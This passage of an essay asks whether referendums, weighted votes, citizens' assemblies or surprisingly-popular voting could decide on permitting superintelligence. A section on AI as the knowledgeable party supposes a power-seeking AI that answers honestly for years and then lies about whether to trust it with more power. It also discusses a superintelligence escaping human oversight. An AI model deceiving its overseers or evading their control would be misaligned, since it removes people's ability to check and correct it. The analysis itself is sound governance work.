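A bigger gap between the theorem and a referendum is that every solver in the model can recognise a better answer when another solver finds it. This sometimes happens in practice, as when a person spots a flaw in a safety plan and can show it to everyone, and then a varied group is valuable. But voters can't see whether permitting or banning superintelligence would turn out better, and some will move the group away from the right answer while believing that they are improving it. The diversity argument is a good reason to let many kinds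 of people look for problems before the vote. It is a much weaker reason to give them all equal votes, since experts could listen to everybody and then decide alone.

### Letting the uninformed stay at home

People who know little could also give up their influence voluntarily. Brennan argued in earlier work that badly informed citizens have a duty not to vote, without saying that the state should stop them. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that abstaining can be rational even when voting takes no effort or money, because of what they called the swing voter's curse.

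Three people want the same thing, and one of them knows the correct answer. If the other two vote by tossing coins, the majority is right with probability 0.75, because it is wrong only when both tosses are wrong. If they abstain, the group is always right. The uninformed votes change the result only when they outvote the informed person, so they can only make the decision worse.

Voters who are better than chance can still make a group's decision worse. If one person is right with probability 0.9 and two others are each right with probability 0.55, the majority of the three is right with probability 0.75, so the group would do better if the other two abstained. In a large electorate whose members vote independently, voters who are right with probability 0.55 would be useful, because there would be enough of them for their errors to cancel.

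Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also includes partisans, who vote for one side whatever the truth is. If one side has more partisans, some uninformed voters should vote for the other side to cancel out the surplus, so that informed voters decide the outcome.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2010, Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested a model of how uninformed people vote when others in their group know the answer. Small groups voted on which of two possible states was the true one, and members earned more if the group got it right. The researchers told some members the answer and the others only the odds. Without partisans, most of the uninformed abstained, even when the odds slightly favoured one option. When there were partisans who always voted for one option, more of the uninformed voted for the other. Their votes didn't fully offset the partisan votes,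 and behaviour varied between people, but turnout and accuracy were close to the model's predictions.

The participants had advantages that voters on AI would lack. They knew whether they were informed, they knew that the informed members were certain to be right, and everybody gained from the same outcome. By contrast, the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least but thought they knew the most. If people could choose to abstain from a vote on AI, modest voters might do so while overconfident ones still voted.

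A sensible voter might also refuse to abstain because she doesn't share the informed voters' interests. If most informed voters own shares in AI companies, her abstention increases the influence of shareholders as much as that of people who understand the technology.

### When the best informed have a stake

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and those companies commonly pay them partly in shares or options. This gives them a financial reason to want development to be allowed, though it doesn't show that they would vote to allow it.

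The same companies have some control over what informed people say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the report. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and risks, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments.

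Excluding everyone who works for these companies would therefore remove the people with the best access to the evidence. Academics and non-profit researchers would remain, but they see less of it, and some depend on donors who already have firm views about the danger. Their incentives may instead favour a ban.

The formula for weights also fails when voters have a conflict of interest, because it assumes that a voter is equally reliable whichever option is correct. Suppose half of a large group of experts own shares and always vote for permission, while the other half are right 90 per cent of the time. If permission is correct, 95 per cent of the group votes for it. If a ban is correct, only 45 per cent votes for the ban, so permission still wins. The majority chooses permission in both cases, even though the experts are right 70 per cent of the time on average.

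Someone who knew about the shares could still learn from this group. A 45 per cent vote for a ban would be strong evidence for a ban, because only 5 per cent would vote that way if permission were right. The experts' votes are useful if people know who owns shares and don't simply follow the majority. Disclosure rules would help more here than extra votes.

Brennan's own principles count against self-interested experts too. *Finding the Epistocrats* notes that his examples of a bad electorate include a corrupt one, whose majority chooses a policy for its own benefit despite a serious risk of harm to the minority. An exam on machine learning wouldn't detect this kind of self-interest.

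A country would not avoid all these problems by holding no vote and leaving the matter to the laboratories or a government agency, because that also gives power to a few people. The laboratories can build the systems because investors have paid for the computers, not because they passed a test of knowledge. If Brennan is right that momentous decisions need competent and reasonable decision-makers, the boards of AI companies have to meet that standard as much as voters do, and nobody has tested them.

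An agency has a better claim, since it can hire experts, forbid them to own shares and publish its reasons. Many countries already let such agencies set interest rates and approve medicines. In those cases, though, the legislature can watch the results for years and change the law if they are bad. An agency that decided whether to permit superintelligence could make a mistake that no later legislature could reverse. The same test results from the same laboratories could also mislead all its officials.

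### AI systems as the knowledgeable party

The most knowledgeable party might not be human. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that rule by a superintelligent system would take the epistocratic argument to its logical extreme. Estlund's objection still applies, because a system could know better than everyone without having the right to rule.

The weights again give such a system less influence than one might expect. If it were right 999,999 times in a million, it would deserve about as much weight as 34 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. In theory, a modest majority of independent citizens should overrule it. The practical case for deferring to it is that citizens aren't independent and may be right less than half the time on questions they can't follow.

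Landemore's argument offers only limited support for keeping humans in charge. Rost points out that it assumes a shared human way of thinking, within which different people notice different things. It leaves open what happens when one party is an AI whose abilities are unlike those of any human group. Many people searching together might still find things the AI had missed, or they might add nothing.

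Rost's main argument is about checks on power. People can leave interest rates to a central bank because legislators understand enough to judge it and can take the power back. A superintelligent system could reverse that relationship, because it would understand the legislators much better than they understood it. Rost tests such an arrangement against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two of these, the failure to limit what the system may decide and the failure to hold up under stress. He sees no such fix for the other two, which are that citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons and that they would have no effective way to contest its power, even if it never abused that power. Checks that normally back each other up would also tend to fail together, since they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

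Consulting a committee of different AI systems may not fully protect a government from error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that if the systems' errors are correlated whichever answer is right, no rule that uses only their votes can reduce the chance of error to zero, however large the committee.

Unanimous approval can be evidence that a plan is dangerous. Suppose ten AI systems review a plan for building superintelligence. If the plan is safe, each approves it with probability 0.8, independently, so all ten approve about 11 per cent of the time. If the plan is dangerous, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of them can detect its flaw, in which case all ten approve. Unanimous approval is then almost twice as likely for a dangerous plan as for a safe one.

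An AI system's competence helps only if the system also answers sincerely. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters say what they believe, but a system that had come to seek more power could answer accurately for years and then lie when people asked whether to trust it with more.

Rost discusses one route to legitimate authority that doesn't require people to understand the reasoning behind a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement, and they can establish this from its record. On that view, an AI system could earn some authority over traffic or hospital schedules, where people can see whether things improve. But a good record there would be weak evidence that people should let the system, or a more powerful successor, govern them.

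## Can deliberation or a different way of counting votes help?

A country could try to make its decision on superintelligence more reliable while keeping every vote equal. Voters, or a sample of them, could study the question together before the vote. Officials could also ask voters for more than a yes or no, and use the extra answers to work out which side is probably right.

### How discussion could make a difficult problem easy

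Suppose 60 per cent of political problems are easy for ordinary voters, meaning that each voter is more likely than not to get them right. Under the New Jury Theorem, the majority in a very large electorate is then right about 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 80 per cent of problems would be easy for members of a citizens' assembly, who are drawn by lot and spend several weekends hearing evidence and discussing it. An assembly of a few hundred people could then be right nearly 80 per cent of the time. For example, if each of 301 members is right with probability 0.6 on easy problems and 0.4 on difficult ones, the majority is right with probability 0.80.

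The members must be clearly better than a coin toss on the easy problems. If their chance of being right is 0.51 on easy problems and 0.49 on hard ones, an assembly of 301 is too small for its members' separate errors to cancel out, and it is right only 58 per cent of the time.

Discussion looks risky under Condorcet's original conditions because it may raise voters' competence while lowering their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this trade-off by treating the discussion as one more common cause to hold fixed. The remaining question is whether the discussion raised voters' competence on that problem.

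The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that being persuaded by someone's reasons is different from copying that person's vote. That seems right, but a persuasive speech can still mislead everyone in the room at once. Discussion can also weaken other shared influences. Fifty people who have seen the same misleading documentary may do better after an hour with someone who can explain what it got wrong.

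### How it could fail

The rise from 60 to 80 per cent is an average, so discussion could still do harm on some problems. Out of every 100 problems, it might make 25 difficult ones easy and 5 easy ones difficult, and superintelligence could be one of those 5.

The briefing is the most likely source of shared error. Everyone in an assembly reads the same documents and hears the same experts, so whoever chooses them strongly influences every member's vote. Suppose a good briefing makes 90 per cent of problems easy and a bad one makes only 40 per cent easy. If the briefing is good four times in five, 80 per cent of problems will be easy for the assembly. If it is good less than two times in five, the assembly does worse than people who never attended.

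One remedy is to hold several assemblies with different organisers, documents and witnesses. If three assemblies are each right with probability 0.8 and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.896. On superintelligence, though, all three might have to rely on test results from the same few laboratories.

Groups also tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Psychologists test this by giving each member of a group some facts the others don't have, so the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 such studies in 2012 and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. In an assembly on AI, an engineer might never mention a crucial fact that nobody else there knows.

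Like-minded groups can also become more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also came to disagree less with one another, which they could easily have mistaken for progress.

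### What have experiments on deliberation measured?

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll partly to avoid these problems. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, put them in mixed small groups with moderators, and let them question competing experts. They then repeat the survey questions in private. They also survey a control group of similar people who stay at home, to subtract any change due to the news.

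In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend and surveyed a control group of 844. Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66 to 34 per cent, and Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. The parties moved closer on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart, so the pattern from Colorado isn't inevitable when groups are mixed and the briefing presents both sides.

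There is also some evidence that people change their minds for good reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. It also finds that different definitions of argument quality have different associations with the outcome, so the size of the effect depends on the definition used. A well-reasoned argument would still mislead people if it relied on a false premise in the briefing.

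Comparing participants with a control group can show that the weekend changed their views on refugees, but not whether their new views were more often correct. It also can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of one-sided briefing documents. To do that, researchers would need a second group that deliberated with different briefing documents.

Oregon has tried to pass the benefits of deliberation on to voters who don't take part. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, first held in 2010, a panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters spends several days studying a ballot measure and questioning its supporters and opponents. The panel then writes a one-page statement of key facts and arguments, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

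John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested one of these statements, on a corporate tax measure, before the 2012 election. They randomly assigned voters who hadn't yet read the pamphlet to see the statement or not. Those who read it did better than a control group on nine of ten factual questions. This is strong evidence that a small panel can inform other people. But the researchers made sure that people read the page, whereas many voters throw the pamphlet away. If a panel's statement contained a mistake, voters would presumably learn that too.

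In 2010 the panel opposed a measure on mandatory prison sentences by 21 votes to 3, and voters passed it with about 57 per cent. To reverse that result, the statement would have had to move at least 7 in every 100 voters from yes to no. If a quarter of voters had read it, that would have been at least 28 per cent of readers. Nobody can say whether the panel or the electorate was right, because people still disagree about sentencing.

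Researchers can measure correctness directly when a question has a known answer. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first guesses. People who discuss how to estimate a tower's height can reject a silly method and combine sensible ones. Such discussion would help an assembly estimate how many jobs AI might replace, but it's less clear what a sensible method is for judging whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

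### Deliberations on AI

One deliberative poll with a control group covered three uses of AI in government: deciding where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme, and whom to release on parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI once they knew more about these cases, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's democracy research centre, CDDRL. Greater knowledge accompanied the change and may have caused it, but supporters and critics of AI could still disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

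Stanford has also worked with Meta on a series of forums. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the first one on generative AI in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains that the next came a year later, when chatbots had begun to be followed by AI agents, which carry out tasks and don't just answer questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a third, held with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a separate poll on a Colorado law, again with control groups. In Taiwan, the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to deliberate in tables of ten. Tang, the country's former digital minister, says each person had to convince the other nine before an idea could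 go further.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Chatbots and other generative AI |
| 2024 | 447 people in Taiwan | Deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements |
| October 2024 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Newer generative AI, including agents |
| October 2025 | 202 people across the United States, 52 in Colorado | A state law on algorithms that make decisions about people |
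| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | AI agents |

Also in November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI glasses and other wearables, with a control group and a test of what participants had learned (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). These events show that ordinary people will spend time discussing AI, and that organisers can run such discussions across borders. But all of their subjects differ from the question of whether anyone may build superintelligence. People have seen chatbots and fraudulent advertisements, and a government can count the advertisements a year later to check whether its policy worked. Meta also sells some of the products its forums discussed, so a sceptic could reasonably ask who chose the questions.

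### A global assembly to set the pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that such agreement won't stop the race, because each company fears that its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same about each other. The governments' fear also sustains the companies' fear, because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American laboratories and officials use against binding rules.

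Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the laboratories and of national governments. (Landemore's case for including everyone in the search for good answers appears in her earlier work; the argument here is mostly about trust.)

They compare the race to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at their post, they catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a hare, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust that the others will stay.

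Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each AI company, racing ahead is worth 6, and slowing down while any other company races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it is more than 60 per cent confident that all the others will. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 85 per cent likely to slow down, its confidence that all four will is 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent, so it races. If it thinks each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, its confidence rises to 66 per cent, so it slows down.

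A small increase in trust could therefore make a large difference, even without a world government to force anyone. Landemore and Tang say that building this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which could supply the verification. But evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and define the risks. An independent assembly is meant to be more credible.

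This is a good answer to people who think a slowdown needs a global regulator, but it depends on the values assigned to the outcomes in the game. If a government believes that a lead is worth 12 and a shared slowdown only 10, it will race even when it is sure that everyone else will slow down. Whether a lead is worth that much depends largely on how dangerous superintelligence is. The assembly could reassure governments that already fear the technology, but it would have to persuade the others, and its members could do that only if they were right about the danger and able to show it.

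It might also be hard to persuade the countries that matter most to accept a representative assembly. If it had 300 members and seats were allocated by world population, about 12 would be American and about 50 Chinese. The US government might not consider that assembly impartial, though giving Americans more seats would make it less representative of humanity. The assembly's majority could also differ from the public's by chance. If an informed public would split 54 to 46, an assembly of 301 people drawn perfectly at random would still have about an 8 per cent chance of a majority for the less popular side.

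Time is another difficulty. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) suggested choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI. In an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that there may not be time for a full worldwide process. She proposes starting with a consultation through the large chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, followed by national assemblies and finally a global one.

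Landemore concedes that the people a chatbot reaches may be unrepresentative, but replies that many early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. This is a fair reply about legitimacy but a weaker one about accuracy, since a mistake about superintelligence might leave no later generation to correct it. She also reports a comparison of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, where the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Models that summarised the public's answers could therefore push them all in the same direction. Using several models would leave a record of their disagreements, but she notes that a few laboratories would still control the models.

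The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though they face some consequences when they do. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips.

Some people who favour citizens' assemblies don't want one on AI soon. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* compares it to a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Later governments could have cited that decision to justify delay. The post also predicts that safety won't come up by default in most countries' discussions. Organisers could put it on the agenda, but they would have to decide how alarming to make the briefing, and that choice would largely determine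 the assembly's answer.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to research that focuses on random selection and deliberation. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together, and how AI might change them. An assembly disbands after a few months, and the millions of people affected by its decision haven't shared its members' experience. Oregon's printed statement is one attempt to address this, but it reaches only the people who read it.

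An assembly could also be given only the part of the question it can answer well. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) recommends that assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk, decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions behaved properly. The paper would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, because that work is fast, technical and sometimes too dangerous to share widely.

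For example, an assembly could decide that nobody may build superintelligence if the chance of human extinction exceeds 1 per cent. That would separate the value judgement from the forecast, which a yes-or-no referendum can't do. But somebody would still have to make the forecast, and the AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about whether the chance was above 1 per cent.

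### The answer that more people give than expected

If an informed minority knows the answer, a different way of counting votes may find it without asking everyone to deliberate. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people what they think the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. The method needs no record of who was right before, so it suits questions that come up only once.

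Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this also know that most people will get it wrong.

Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would if it were not. People know these two figures and start by thinking the two cases equally likely. Someone who leans towards yes treats that leaning as evidence and puts the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, so they predict that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent of people will say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts the probability at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts 66 per cent.

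Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 per cent say "yes" and 40 per cent say "no". On average, people predict that 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73 per cent, will say "yes" and 27 per cent will say "no". More people say "no" than predicted, so "no" wins with a minority of the votes. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90 per cent would have said "yes", compared with an average prediction of about 77 per cent, and "yes" would have won.

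Giving more weight to confident people won't always produce the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues describe two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes, yes voters are 67 per cent confident and no voters are 83 per cent confident. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right. But people predict that about 81 per cent will say yes to the first question and about 42 per cent to the second.

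The researchers tested the method on 490 items, including questions about American state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions, and art professionals' and lay people's guesses at the prices of paintings. Overall, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

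The art results show that the method is most useful when voters share the same caution. Professionals know that most paintings are cheap, so they are cautious about naming a high price. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a $100,000 painting was worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Majority voting counted the same caution once for every voter, which made the group less accurate than its members. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 per cent.

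Something similar could happen with a rare danger. If most experts say a new technology is safe because most technologies are, a minority who have seen a specific fault might lose the vote but still be larger than anyone expected.

The method can't produce knowledge that nobody has. According to PsyPost, Seung explains that it assumes someone has the specialised information, but not who. Prelec and colleagues accept that it can fail when the evidence is misleading, and suggest asking what is more likely given current evidence. That may be the best question anyone can ask about superintelligence, but it may disappoint people who want to know whether they will survive.

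The method also assumes that people have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each case. Suppose 10 per cent of voters believe a false story that a laboratory has proved superintelligence safe and vote for permission, while everyone expects only 3 per cent to do so. Permission would win with a tenth of the vote, because the method can't distinguish private knowledge from a private mistake. If polls were published and everyone predicted the latest result, the "surprise" would mostly reflect polling errors and late changes of mind.

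In a real referendum, people could also lie about their predictions. Suppose 45 per cent support a ban, 55 per cent oppose it, and everyone honestly expects an even split. The ban loses, as it would under majority rule. But if its supporters all claim to expect no votes for it, the average prediction for the ban falls to 27.5 per cent, and the ban wins because its actual share is higher. Its opponents could respond by claiming to expect that everyone will vote for it. If everyone on both sides lies in this way, the average prediction for the ban equals its opponents' share of the vote, so the ban wins only if it has a majority, just as under majority rule. But if one side is better organised, a minority can win.

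Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate predictions and for answers that prove surprisingly popular, so that honest answers earn the most. That could work for a paid panel. In a national vote on superintelligence, though, many people would care far more about the result than about any reward officials could afford, and it would be hard to pay them according to their answers while keeping the ballot secret.

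A government could more safely use the method to get advice. It could privately ask several hundred AI researchers whether a proposed system would stay under human control and how they expect their colleagues to answer. If 30 per cent said no when the group had expected 10 per cent, officials would have reason to find out what the 30 per cent knew before letting anyone build the system.
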